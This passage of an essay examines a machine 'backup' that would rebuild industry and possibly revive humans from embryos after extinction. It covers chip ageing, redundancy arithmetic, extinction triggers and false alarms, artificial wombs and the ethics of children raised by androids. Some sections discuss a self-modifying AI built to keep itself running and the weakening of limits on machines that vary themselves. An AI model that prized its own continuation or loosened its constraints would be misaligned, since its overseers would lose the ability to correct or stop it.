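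A better objection is that robots break down. A robot made from car parts would probably be less precise and less reliable than its builder, and building it would wear the builder out. If each generation is worse than the last, the robots may all break down before they have built up an industry. With hands like Tesla's, each robot would need a replacement hand every three weeks on average to keep both hands working.

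The number of robots at the start therefore matters a great deal. A single accident could end a project that began with two, but a group of a thousand could keep going for years on parts salvaged from one another while the AI learned to make better ones. The growth in shipments supports Byrnes's argument here. Tens of thousands of humanoids now exist, along with far more industrial robots with good motors and gears, and there will be more to salvage every year. Chinese makers shipped most of the humanoids, and many are probably still in China, so a backup elsewhere would benefit from keeping its own.

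Byrnes's scenario also depends on how much computing power the AI needs. He believes that one chip could eventually run an AI of human ability, but acknowledges that the plan could stall if he is wrong. If there were 300 million usable chips and each robot needed only one, chips would not be a constraint. At 10,000 chips per robot, the same supply could support at most 30,000 robots, and the AI would have to guard data centres instead of collecting graphics cards from people's homes.

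Byrnes assumes that the AI has unlimited time, but it has only until its salvaged chips fail. He would simplify chip production by drawing circuits with electron beams, and would make up for the slowness with warehouses full of millions of machines. This is plausible for an AI that doesn't care about cost, but it must build the warehouses while its old chips still work. The critic thought that rebuilding might take 300 to 3,000 years, because the easily reached ores are gone and the AI would have little computing power. If half of the surviving chips failed every 20 years, a stock of 300 million would fall to about 9,000 after 300 years, and the last one would fail after about 560. An AI could just manage to rebuild the industry in 300 years if it could run on the chips that were left, but if it needed 3,000 years, it would run out of chips long before it could make any.

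## Could the machines wait for centuries and start at the right moment?

Chips and robots age before a catastrophe as well as after it. A backup finished this century might be needed in ten years, in a thousand or never, and it could wait in two ways. A dormant system stays sealed and unpowered, so its parts don't wear from use, but nobody finds out when one of them decays. A system that runs continuously wears out its parts and uses power, but it can find faults and repair them.

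### Ageing in storage

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison to a dormant backup, because their electronics sit unpowered for decades and then have to work once. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, warned in *Electronic Materials Aging* (2020) that reliable performance after 40 to 60 years of unmonitored storage poses "difficult, and perhaps unrealistic, challenges". A backup might have to wait ten times as long and then keep working.

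Chips age even without power because atoms drift slowly through solid materials. Over decades, atoms can drift the full thickness of some of a chip's metal layers. Larger components tolerate more of this damage because they give the current more parallel paths, which is another reason to use coarse chips. Circuit boards also warp, and their solder joints crack.

Batteries lose their charge as their chemicals react. A reserve battery avoids most of this by keeping its electrolyte solid, or in a separate container, until the power is needed. Oils evaporate, creep out of bearings or thicken into gum, so dry lubricants such as molybdenum disulphide are better. Metal seals last longer than rubber ones, which harden and crack. Flash memory holds data as trapped electric charge, which can leak away within a few decades. The system would have to wake up and rewrite the data, or keep a master copy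 on something like the engraved disks proposed for lunar archives.

Cold slows most of these processes. The usual formula for the rate of chemical ageing at absolute temperature $T$ is

$$R=R_0\,e^{-E/(k_BT)}$$

where $R_0$ is a constant, $E$ is the energy barrier to the reaction and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, parts age about 240 times more slowly at −25 °C than at 25 °C. A thousand years in a cold lunar cave would then do as much damage as four years in a warm room. However, JASON cautions that most real ageing is more complicated than this. Cold also strains joints between materials that shrink by different amounts.

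Direct evidence covers only a few decades. JASON reviews storage studies of up to 28 years in which ordinary commercial chips in plastic packages survived, though some of the circuit boards had deteriorated.

Collins and Crowder (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Dormant Storage Components*, treat damage to a dormant part as something that can only grow. They therefore recommend ongoing assessment, with upgrades or replacements when needed. The engineering textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* likewise treats stored missiles as a periodic inspection problem.

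Regular inspection and repair make a large difference over centuries. Suppose a unit has an even chance of lasting 50 years in storage, with the same risk of failure every year. Its chance of still working after 300 years is $2^{-6}$, or 1.6%. If something inspected it every five years and repaired any fault, it would be in working order about 97% of the time until the spares ran out. Inspections need to be gentle, because severe tests can damage parts that still pass, which JASON calls "walking wounded".

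A backup would therefore work best with most of its machines dormant and a few maintenance robots running. Those robots would need to make repairs that today's robots can't make without human help.

### What Voyager shows about long service

The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, are the best-known machines to have run for decades where no one could physically reach them. According to Discover's *After 49 Years in Space, Voyager 1 Is One Light-Day From Earth* (2026), their designers planned for them to run for five years.

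Some of Voyager 1's parts have also worked after long periods of disuse. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* reports that in October 2024 the craft switched to a transmitter it had not used since 1981. SpaceWar's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) reports that in 2025 engineers revived thrusters they had considered dead since 2004. They wanted a spare set because residue was clogging the fuel tubes of the thrusters in use. The transmitter worked after 43 years of disuse, but it is only one part on one spacecraft.

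The Voyagers have needed a lot of help from Earth. Each loses about 4 watts of power a year as its plutonium decays, and if its fuel lines froze it would stop communicating with Earth. Engineers spent months planning a maneuver that switched off three devices on Voyager 2 and switched on three others, which saved nearly 10 watts and kept the craft warm enough (Bartels, 2026, *NASA's Voyager 2 survives daring 'big bang' maneuver*). They hope this will give it two more years. No sensor measures the coldest parts of the fuel lines, because the original designers did not expect them to freeze. NASA explains that engineers making repairs often consult decades-old documents whose writers did not foresee the present faults.

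Automatic protection can add to the danger. Fox News' *NASA shuts off Voyager 1 instrument to save power* reports that after an unexpected drop in the craft's power in February 2026, engineers turned off an instrument before its own protection system could react. Recovery from an automatic shutdown would have been slow and risky. In November 2026 the team was dealing with another communication fault (Gohd, 2026, *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone*). Voyager is good evidence that hardware can last half a century, but because engineers keep intervening, it is weak evidence that hardware can last that long unattended.

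### Bunkers, orbit and the Moon

A storage site has to protect the machines and also let them reach the Earth's surface when they are needed.

| Site | Radiation | Temperature | Power | Access to the Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep bunker | Rock stops nearly all cosmic rays | Steady, if water stays out | Surface panels, underground heat or a nuclear source | Immediate, unless the exit is blocked |
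| Low orbit | The Earth's magnetic field gives some protection | Swings about 16 times a day | Sunlight, with short interruptions | Re-entry capsule |
| Lunar lava tube | Rock stops most of it | Steady, perhaps −25 °C | Surface panels, with nights lasting two weeks | Rocket from the Moon, then re-entry |

A bunker can fail in ordinary times. Water from melting permafrost entered parts of the Svalbard seed vault, according to an article in The Conversation, an outlet in which academics write for the public. According to the same article, automatic re-entry from orbit is entirely feasible, and low orbit is preferable to deep space because of Earth's magnetic field.

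But a spacecraft at the height of the International Space Station falls back to Earth within a few years unless it has fuel to raise its orbit. Above about 1,000 km it could stay up for centuries, but there it would pass through a belt of trapped radiation. JASON also notes that spacecraft parts fail 5 to 150 times as often during launch as in flight, so the machines would need a thorough check on arrival.

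The Moon is a better place to wait, but returning from it would be harder because a rocket and its propellant would have to last as long as everything else. Nuclear batteries also weaken with time. After 300 years, plutonium-238 gives off only about 9% of its original heat, while americium-241 still gives off about 62%. A bunker seems the best place for the heavy machines because it has the easiest access to the ruins of industry. Smaller stations in orbit or on the Moon could store spare records and monitor the Earth.

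### The arithmetic of copies

Spreading the backup over several sites protects it from local accidents. If each of $n$ units has a chance $p$ of lasting, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For ten units with a 50% chance each, this is 99.9%.

Independence is the weak point. A common-cause failure is one event or design fault that disables every copy, such as a software error or a bad batch of capacitors. If its probability is $c$, the chance becomes

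$$P=(1-c)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

With $c$ at 20%, five units give 77.5% and ten give about 80%, and no number of extra units can raise the figure above 80%. Halving the common risk would bring ten units to about 90%. The builders should therefore spend money on different chips, software and power sources before they pay for an eleventh copy, but units of different designs can't easily share spare parts.

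Copies also help less over long waits than the first figure suggests. If each unit has a 50% chance of lasting 100 years, its chance of lasting 500 years is about 3%. The chance that at least one of the ten lasts that long is only 27%, even with no common-cause failure, so the survivors have to replace the units that fail.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what would allow anything, from computer files to a civilisation, to survive forever. A single object with the same chance of surviving each year, however high, will eventually be lost. He then imagines one copy in the first year, two in the second and so on, with every failed copy rebuilt at the end of the year. If $q$ is the yearly chance that a copy fails, the chance that the line never dies out is

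$$P=(1-q)(1-q^2)(1-q^3)\cdots$$

With $q$ at one half, the line has a 29% chance of surviving forever. Nearly all of the risk falls in the first few years, when there are few copies. A line that started with ten copies and then added one a year would have a 99.8% chance, so the population doesn't need to grow exponentially.

Both results again assume that the copies fail independently. If the chance of losing every copy at once is a constant $\varepsilon$ per year, the chance of lasting $n$ years can't exceed $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the chance of lasting a thousand years is at most about 37%.

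### Many copies or one clever machine

Eubanks compares many varied copies with a single intelligent system that survives by predicting danger. In his example, every odd-numbered turn of a game is safe to play except odd multiples of 999, which are fatal. Among many copies with different habits, some will happen to skip turn 999, and their descendants will carry on. A single system gets no second attempt, so it has to work out the exception before turn 999.

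The single system must also predict its own behavior. To last indefinitely, it must be able to replace its parts and rewrite its program, including any rule that requires it to keep running. Before each change, it would have to check that no later chain of changes could remove that rule. Eubanks connects this with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. By the same reasoning, no general method can determine, for every self-modifying machine, whether it will eventually shut itself down.

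This objection is serious if von Neumann's Ark relies on one AI that keeps improving itself, but it doesn't show that such an AI would fail. Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they have kept simple. Eubanks acknowledges this. A backup could have a small fixed core that the rest of the system is not allowed to alter, though that core would still need protection from decay and design mistakes.

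Exact copies share the same faults, so a strategy of making many copies also needs variety. Builders could provide some variety at the start by using several designs. Letting the machines vary by themselves would provide more, but it would weaken any limits on what they do.

### Recognising that nobody is left

A trigger is the rule or device that determines that the catastrophe has happened and starts the backup. The simplest kind activates the backup when a signal stops arriving. Spacecraft already carry a trigger of this kind, which Morgan describes in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. A timer counts down from a set value, usually several days, and every command from Earth resets it. If it reaches zero, the craft responds as though its own equipment had failed.

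The Cassini spacecraft, sent to Saturn, would first enter a low-power safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. If none came, it would change its radio equipment in stages, pausing five to seven hours between them, and repeat the whole sequence until a command arrived. Other alarms on the craft went off only if a bad reading persisted, so brief disturbances did not trigger them.

A backup would instead need to treat the same silence as a possible sign of failure on Earth, but silence alone is poor evidence of that. Bartels mentions that the only antenna able to communicate with Voyager 2 was down for repairs in late 2025 and early 2026. A backup set to start after several days of silence would have started during those repairs. People on Earth could also wrongly conclude that a backup had failed. Voyager 1 sent no usable data for five months but was still receiving commands (NASA, 2024).

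Scheduled human contact is a somewhat better sign that people are alive than an automatic signal, which might continue for years after everyone had died. Wardens could visit the site or answer questions that need a person. If they missed an appointment, sensors could check for city lights, radio traffic, exhaust gases and the vibration of heavy industry. The system would also need to check on the ground, because a long power cut could remove several of these signs while people were still alive, and solar street lamps might keep shining after everyone had died. The Conversation suggests a limited robot crew on Earth that could wake an orbiting store.

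According to the *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, each Voyager spacecraft carries stored instructions for continuing its mission if it can no longer receive commands. Starting these instructions by mistake would do little harm, because the craft would only keep making observations. A backup's first response to silence could be equally harmless, such as inspecting its equipment and transmitting a request for a reply.

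### Why most alarms would be false

Extinction is rare, so even a good alarm would usually be wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the trigger never misses it, and the yearly chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. When the alarm goes off, the probability that it is true is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.9999\times0.001}\approx 9\%$$

Starting the machines on that evidence would be a false activation about ten times out of eleven.

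Adding independent tests quickly reduces the risk of a false start. Suppose each added test always confirms a real extinction but also wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. One positive result raises the probability that the extinction is real from 9% to 50%, a second raises it to 91%, and a third to 99%. Real tests would also miss some extinctions. If each test failed to recognise a real extinction one time in twenty, about 14% of real extinctions would fail at least one of the three tests, and the backup would not start when it was needed.

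Waiting is an easy way to check an alarm, since most false alarms come from faults that people will repair. If half of the remaining false alarms end each month, only about one in 4,000 lasts a year, and an alarm that has lasted that long is almost certainly true. But if one false alarm in a hundred comes from a permanent fault, such as a dead receiver, waiting can't raise the probability that the alarm is true above about 91%. Adding a second receiver of a different design would help more than waiting another year.

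The risk of waiting depends on how well the machines survive storage. A unit with an even chance of lasting 100 years has only a 0.7% chance of failing during a one-year wait, which is a very small risk to accept for going from 9% to 91%. Over a 50-year wait, the chance of failure would be 29%, and the solar panels, robots and chips left in the ruins would also decay. On these figures, a wait of one to a few years seems reasonable for extinction, but even a month may be too long if survivors need help.

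Multiple copies make false activation more likely. If ten units each have an independent trigger with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that at least one starts by mistake within a century is 63%. Requiring two units to raise the alarm in the same year reduces the group's false-alarm rate to about 1 in 22,000 a year. The chance that enough units survive falls only slightly, from 99.9% for at least one of ten to 98.9% for at least two. This works only if the false alarms are independent, and one broken transmitter on Earth could cut off the signal to all ten.

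### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system that would launch a nuclear counter-attack if an enemy strike had destroyed the high command. Blair (1993) based his account in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. The best-documented event is a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart.

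In Blair's account, the General Staff, the highest military body, first had to activate the system by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Electronic devices then monitored for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. If they detected both, the station would send a launch order to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit the order to fire. Crews at the missile sites did not have to take part.

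Accounts differ on how much the people inside the bunker could decide. Blair describes a small team that only carried out certain mechanical procedures. West Hawaii Today (2012), in a column on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who had visited the bunkers, says that a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts their number at three. HFUnderground's wiki page *Dead Hand System* says the system would stand down if the link to the General Staff survived and there were no further signs of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. If the link was dead, authority to launch would pass to whoever was in the bunker. A "mechanical" step may have given the team a veto in practice, but these accounts don't establish whether it did.

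People could reduce the base-rate problem by arming the backup only when they expect a crisis. If they armed it 1% of the time, and every extinction fell within that time, there would be a hundred times fewer false alarms, and the 9% in the earlier example would become 91%. But the backup would be disarmed during a catastrophe that came without warning. As a compromise, people could give it a short waiting period during a war or pandemic and a much longer one at other times. They would then have to decide who has the authority to change or cancel that setting, which is a question of governance.

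Perimeter also shows how a durable system can give people more time to decide. In a magazine article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another source claim that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A backup that could safely wait for years would have even less need to act on the first alarm.

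Yarynich thought keeping Perimeter secret was foolish because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. The builders of a backup would have a different reason to publicize it, since survivors couldn't cancel a countdown they had never heard of.

### Survivors who cannot answer

A catastrophe might leave people alive but without radios, power or any idea that a machine was waiting for a reply. Even accurate sensors could then give a false sign of extinction, because the cities really would be dark. If collapses that silence the world were ten times as likely as extinctions, humanity would be extinct in only about 9% of the cases where the world went silent. Waiting a year would hardly change this, since survivors might need generations to build a transmitter.

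The machines would have to search for survivors. If each search had an independent 50% chance of finding any, ten searches without success would raise the probability of extinction from 9% to about 99%. But all ten searches might miss people in a sealed shelter, and frightened people might hide from robots. The searchers could leave printed notices, food and a simple way to answer, such as a large lever or a pattern of stones visible from above.

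A staged start would limit the harm if the searches still missed someone. Cassini's sequence of actions and pauses is a reasonable model, with much longer pauses. The backup could first repair itself and broadcast in many languages. After several years without a reply, it could begin making spare parts from scrap at its own site, and only much later open mines or take over farmland. One of Morgan's rules, the usual assumption among spacecraft designers that only one fault occurs at a time, would need to change because a catastrophe large enough to silence humanity could also damage the backup's receivers, sensors and search robots.

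## Could the machines bring people back, and what if they could not?

After detecting that humans had died out, a backup meant to restore people would have to thaw or rebuild human embryos, carry them to birth outside a body, and raise the children until there were enough adults to continue without the machines. Fertility clinics thaw embryos every day, but nobody has taken a placental mammal from fertilised egg to birth outside a body or raised a child with machines alone.

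### Embryos in cold storage

In July 2025 a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo frozen in 1994. His doctor counted 11,148 days in storage, or about 30.5 years, and called it a record, according to *Ohio couple welcomes baby boy from 30-year-old frozen embryo* (2025), but Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives at least 31 years and 56 days. Either figure is well above the storage times of about 12, 20 and 25 years for the earlier births listed in *The Impact of Embryo Storage Time on Pregnancy and Perinatal Outcomes*.

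One birth shows that an embryo can develop into a baby after 30 years in frozen storage, but not how often this would work. According to Semafor's *World's 'oldest baby' is born from 30-year-old embryo* (2025), the couple received three embryos, two survived to be transferred, and one developed.

Larger studies cover much shorter periods, and they disagree. *Effects of vitrified cryopreservation duration on IVF and neonatal outcomes* followed 31,143 patients. It found that 98.6% of embryos stored for up to three months survived thawing, compared with 71.1% of those stored for more than two years. The babies' birth weights and rates of abnormality did not differ with storage time. *Storage duration of vitrified embryos does not affect pregnancy and neonatal outcomes* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found no harm from longer storage.

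If the fall in survival came from steady decay, it would rule out long storage. If the older group had spent three years in the freezer on average, only about 4% would survive 30 years at that rate of loss, and finding two good embryos out of three would be surprising. More likely, the older embryos were different from the start, because clinics tend to use their best embryos first and their freezing technique has improved.

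The method of freezing also matters. *Does Prolonged Preservation of Blastocysts Affect the Implantation and Live Birth Rate?* explains that slow freezing gives cells time to lose water, so less ice forms inside them, while the newer method, vitrification, solidifies them very quickly. The 1994 embryo was almost certainly slow-frozen. Vitrification gives better results today, but it hasn't been in wide use long enough for anyone to test it over 30 years.

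Next Nature suggests that frozen embryos could in theory last for thousands or even millions of years, and points out that microscopic animals called rotifers revived after 24,000 years in the cold. But rotifers, unlike human embryos, evolved to survive drying and freezing. At −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, chemical decay practically stops, but radiation damage continues and a frozen cell can't repair it. Natural background radiation delivers very roughly 1 milligray a year, or about 1 gray after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand. A dose of 4 or 5 grays received at once kills about half of adults. Storage for a thousand years therefore looks plausible, but storage for a million looks implausible without extremely good shielding.

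In open space the dose is more than a hundred times higher. As Edwards replies, embryos are easier to shield than astronauts because they are so small, but three metres of rock on every side of even a small freezer would weigh about 300 tonnes. A cave on the Moon or a deep bunker is already surrounded by rock.

### The half of pregnancy nobody has bridged

An artificial womb holds a fetus in a container of fluid and supplies oxygen and nutrients through the umbilical cord. Its designers want to treat extremely premature babies, so it takes over late in pregnancy. Vence's *Artificial Womb Supports Premature Fetal Lamb Development* reports that the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept lambs alive in one for up to four weeks in 2017. The youngest were at a stage similar to a human fetus of 23 weeks, but they had already spent about 105 days of a 147-day sheep pregnancy inside a ewe. A second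 system, EVE, supported smaller lambs of 600 to 700 grams, which Lab Manager's *Artificial Womb Technology Breaks Its 4 Minute Mile* compares to a human fetus of 24 weeks.

The most recent advance comes from fetaLife, a project at two hospitals in Barcelona. It kept a sheep fetus in fluid for 21 days, up from 12 in 2023, according to Onda Cero's *BCNatal aconsegueix mantenir un fetus prematur en una placenta artificial*. Irispress' *El proyecto fetaLife de BCNatal para los prematuros más extremos* (2026) reports that a sheep called Gaia survived for more than 13 months after birth, with normal neurological development. The Philadelphia lambs had lasted a week longer in fluid nine years earlier, although El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno* (2026) calls the 21 days the longest result reported before human trials. The main improvement is in how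 well the animals do afterwards, and the evidence for that is still a handful of sheep.

No human baby appears to have been placed in an artificial womb yet. In 2023 the US drug regulator asked its advisers how the first human trials should work (FDA, 2023). One of its neonatologists, An Massaro, told them the hardest question was "how much unknown is acceptable", according to MIT Technology Review's *Everything you need to know about artificial wombs* (2023). By then researchers had tested the devices on hundreds of lambs and some piglets. In June 2026, *The EXTra-uterine Environment for Neonatal Development (EXTEND)* (Wawrla-Zepf and Flake, 2026) still presented the Philadelphia system as a future treatment. The Barcelona team hopes to begin a human trial in late 2028 or early 2029 and doesn't expect general use before 2035.

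In 2016 two laboratories reported growing human embryos in a dish for 12 to 13 days after fertilisation. They stopped because law or professional guidelines in many countries set a limit of 14 days. Researchers have taken animal embryos further. In 2021 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew mouse embryos in rotating bottles from day 5.5 to day 11 of a pregnancy that lasts about 20 days. By then the embryos had beating hearts and the beginnings of limbs, but they died because they had grown too large to absorb enough oxygen from outside and had no placenta to supply it. In 2023 researchers in China grew monkey embryos in a dish until day 25.

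Human development therefore has a gap from about two weeks after fertilisation to about 21 weeks of pregnancy, the earliest that any baby is known to have been born and survived. Doctors count pregnancy from about two weeks before fertilisation, so the gap lasts roughly 17 weeks, or nearly half the time from fertilisation to birth. All the organs and the placenta form during this period.

Existing artificial wombs can't simply be used earlier in pregnancy, because they connect to blood vessels in the umbilical cord and a 12-week fetus weighs only about as much as a few coins. Smithsonian Magazine's *Artificial wombs for premature babies might soon begin human trials* states that the devices cannot grow a baby from conception. A backup would need living tissue in which the embryo could implant and grow its own placenta, and Next Nature proposes using frozen womb tissue connected to an artificial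 womb. This would avoid having to transfer a fetus from its mother. Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* describes that transfer as the most critical moment in the Barcelona procedure, because the team must move a fetus of 400 or 500 grams before the cord can close. However, someone would have to keep the placenta alive for nine months.

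The experiments needed to close the gap would involve human fetuses, and many would fail. Medicine has no strong reason to do them, since premature babies have already been through the early months of gestation. If people never do these experiments, the machines would have to, with nobody left to consent or object.

### Why DNA is not enough

Storing only DNA, or a computer file of its sequence, would not be enough to bring people back, although DNA lasts longer than a living cell and a file can last longer still. A genome, like von Neumann's tape, is only a description. For the first couple of days, a human embryo relies mainly on proteins and other molecules that the mother put into the egg. The egg also supplies the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, which have a small genome of their own. Sperm and eggs mark their DNA chemically in different ways, and an embryo usually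 needs both sets of marks to develop normally.

| What the backup stores | What the machines must still supply |
|---|---|
| Embryos | A womb |
| Eggs and sperm | Fertilisation, then a womb |
| Frozen body cells | Eggs, and a safe way to turn the cells into embryos |
| DNA without living cells | An undamaged copy of the DNA, a living cell to put it in, then everything above |
| A sequence file | Machines that write a whole human genome, then everything above |

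As a compromise, Hein and Baxter suggest that an interstellar probe could carry stem cells, receive genomes by radio, print the DNA on arrival and use it to reprogram the cells. A laboratory has built a machine that turns data into DNA, but Hein and Baxter note that it is extremely inefficient. For a backup on Earth, the main lesson is that some living cells have to survive the wait even if most of the genomes are stored as data.

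A baby also needs microbes, which it normally picks up from its mother and other people. Hein and Baxter are right that a seedship would need to bring these microbes, although they put the number at ten thousand for each human cell and current estimates are closer to one for one. A backup should include frozen samples of human gut bacteria alongside its embryos.

Storing eggs and sperm separately might be the best choice. The only extra step is fertilisation, which clinics perform routinely, and Edwards points out that separate storage would address the objection to leaving embryos frozen forever.

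### Two plans that would end with people

The essay in Next Nature was a popular version of a longer review, *Android Noahs and embryo Arks* (2021), by Matthew Edwards of the University of Toronto. Edwards accepts that systems for complete ectogenesis do not yet exist, but expects infertile women and other would-be parents to create demand for them.

The design of his "lifeboat" depends on how long the disaster lasts. For a decade or so, people would shelter in bunkers or orbiting craft. For somewhat longer disasters, frozen embryos would replace part of the adult crew, because they need hardly any food or space. Deep bunkers holding only embryos and androids (human-shaped robots) might last up to a century, limited by their refrigeration and power. Beyond that, craft would wait in orbit, perhaps around Mars, with even their AI switched off most of the time. Each would eventually send down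 plants, then small animals, then larger mammals, sometimes hundreds or thousands of years apart. Human embryos would probably come last, once androids had a working farm.

This order is sensible because each arrival would test conditions for the next. If the animals fell ill, the machines could detect this before any child was born. However, every kind of mammal would need its own artificial womb, so the machines would face this unsolved problem long before they tried to produce humans.

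Gale and Wandel, writing in the same journal, called the plan science fiction. Edwards replied that he had relied only on current medical and scientific research. That is fair for the separate pieces of the plan, but there is little research to rely on for the early months of pregnancy.

The version with a mixed crew deserves more attention than Edwards gives it. A refuge with a few women willing to carry pregnancies could use stored embryos with today's medicine, and the children would have human parents. The embryos could add genetic diversity to a group of twenty survivors decades before machines could use them to bring people back after everyone had died.

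Hein and Baxter's "Founder" probe is meant for another star system, where there would be no ruins to salvage and no breathable air. It would survey the system, mine it, copy some of its own machinery and build a habitat before growing any people. Hein and Baxter expect it to need at least as much general intelligence as a probe that plans its own scientific research, because it would have more goals and much less room for error. If the habitat lost its air, for example, everyone inside would die.

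They also retell Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", in which the AI carrying human embryos to Alpha Centauri loses so much memory to failing parts that it forgets its mission's purpose. A last backup memory saves the embryos. The story ends before the AI has to raise a child.

### Raising children without adults

Earlier writers on seedships thought androids with good language software would be adequate parents. Hein and Baxter think this may be optimistic, because nobody fully understands what children get from the people around them.

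One speculation concerns infants who grow up with no adults at all. An encouraging case is the sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua developed among themselves in the 1970s. It shows that children can invent a language, but it is little evidence of whether they can do without care, because those children had families and teachers, even if they shared no language with them. The anthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that a group with no adults would develop pathologically and die out.

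Research on orphanages is closer to the situation of children raised by machines, because the orphans had food and shelter but very little individual attention. From 2000, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions to foster families or continued institutional care. The fostered children did better on intelligence and emotional attachment, especially if they moved before the age of about two. Children therefore need more than being fed and kept clean. The project can't show whether a patient, responsive machine would be more like the foster family or the institution.

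Edwards imagines a farm with animals, libraries, a group of "siblings", and androids that are not quite parents but might come close to an aunt or uncle. He also wants the system thoroughly tested on Earth first. I think this testing proposal is the weakest part of his case. Testing whether machines alone can raise a child means keeping a child away from people for years, when people are available and there is no emergency to excuse it. A more acceptable test would give robots a growing share of the work in ordinary families and nurseries. It would uncover many faults, but it wouldn't show how a child is affected by having no human to turn to.

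Even if android-raised children were healthy and cheerful, some people might still believe that they had missed something essential. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments about AI made by guests on a popular podcast. Disputes over extinction and jobs were mostly about forecasts and causes, but disputes over AI companions depended much more on values and on what counts as real human connection. One guest did not deny that an artificial companion had reduced people's loneliness, but he doubted that relief from such a companion was the thing worth having.

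The builders would also have to decide what the androids should teach. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to give the children a particular religion or political outlook, and note that ordinary parents do this all the time. Even if the androids taught as little as possible, the upbringing would still influence the children's values. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, robots supply the first children of a colony with everything they want, and their descendants never think of restricting the supply of anything.

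### How many people would be enough?

Genetics sets a lower bound that a freezer could meet fairly easily. If a population has $N$ breeding members, chance removes about $1/(2N)$ of its genetic variety in each generation, so that after $t$ generations the share remaining is

$$\frac{H_t}{H_0}=\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\right)^t$$

Fifty people would keep about 90% of their genetic variety over ten generations, and 500 would keep 99%. Rare variants are lost more easily. A gene variant carried on 1% of chromosomes has only a 63% chance of being present among 50 unrelated founders, but is almost certain to be present among 500. Stored sperm from thousands of donors could add genetic variety to a small population later.

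If 71% of embryos survive thawing, 30% of those reach birth and 90% of the babies grow up, 500 adults would take about 2,600 embryos, which would fit in one clinic storage tank. The 30% is the least reliable figure because it is roughly what might be expected with a human womb rather than an artificial one.

Caring for children is harder to scale up than storage. At 20 births a year, the machines would need about 28 years to produce enough babies for 500 adults, and would be looking after about 360 children by the time the eldest turned 18. One robot for every four children would mean 90 robots, all needing spare parts.

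The machines could instead raise only 20 children and wait for them to grow up. These adults could then raise later children themselves, and some of the women might choose to carry stored embryos. Far fewer people would grow up without human parents, and the artificial wombs would only have to work for one small group. But the plan would depend on what 20 young adults wanted to do with their lives and bodies, and pressing them to reproduce would mean treating them as equipment.

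### Is it fair to the children?

The philosopher Konrad Szocik is the best-known opponent of Edwards's plan. In *Humanity should colonize space in order to survive but not with embryo*, Szocik (2021) concedes that sending embryos could effectively preserve the species if the technology worked, but argues that this is not what saving humanity should mean. According to Edwards's reply, Szocik wants living "witnesses" to link the generations; without them, children born a million years after everyone else had died would in effect be a new species. Szocik also insists that settlers have a right to some assured quality of life.

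Edwards answers that a break between generations is normal for oak trees and cicadas, and that humans could live through one before ordinary family life resumed. He asks critics to weigh the sacrifices of the first children against the thriving generations that might follow.

This justification is risky because it could excuse almost any amount of suffering in the first group if enough people came later. A better defence is that the children would otherwise never have existed. Being raised by androids can't leave them worse off than being raised by human parents, because that was never possible for them. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say whom the machines have wronged.

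The argument is limited because some lives might not be worth living. A child in constant pain from a faulty womb, or one so deprived of affection that it could never trust anyone, does not benefit from the fact that the planet would otherwise be empty. An unborn person also loses nothing by staying unborn, so the machines would have no duty to hurry. They could spend another century on animal experiments without harming any child, as long as the embryos remained viable.

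As a safeguard, Edwards would pause births if infants developed badly, until the cause was known. Under a stricter rule, the programme would begin with a very small group and let its members grow up before creating anyone else, because some harms of a strange childhood appear only in adulthood. Those members should also be free to stop the programme.

### If only the machines carried on

If the machines never got the early months of pregnancy to work, or if the freezer failed, they might still mine, build and do research for thousands of years. Whether this would count as humanity continuing depends on what was worth preserving, and people who disagree about that would put different things in the backup.

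| What matters most | What the backup should carry | Are machines alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated progress | Archives, laboratories and an AI that can extend the work | Yes |
| Passing human character on to descendants of any kind | An AI steeped in human culture, with rich records of daily life | Yes, if they really inherit it |
| Human lives | Embryos or sex cells, wombs, homes and carers | No |
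| Conscious experience | People, animals, or machines known to be conscious | Only if machines can feel |
| Human choice | A record of what people agreed to, and a way to hand back control | Only if people chose it |

Von Neumann's Ark is easiest to justify if accumulated progress matters more than the species that produced it. An AI that continued science would preserve thousands of years of work, even if it never revived anyone. But people value most knowledge for what it lets somebody do, understand or enjoy, so it is unclear whether curing a disease would count as progress if no living thing could catch it.

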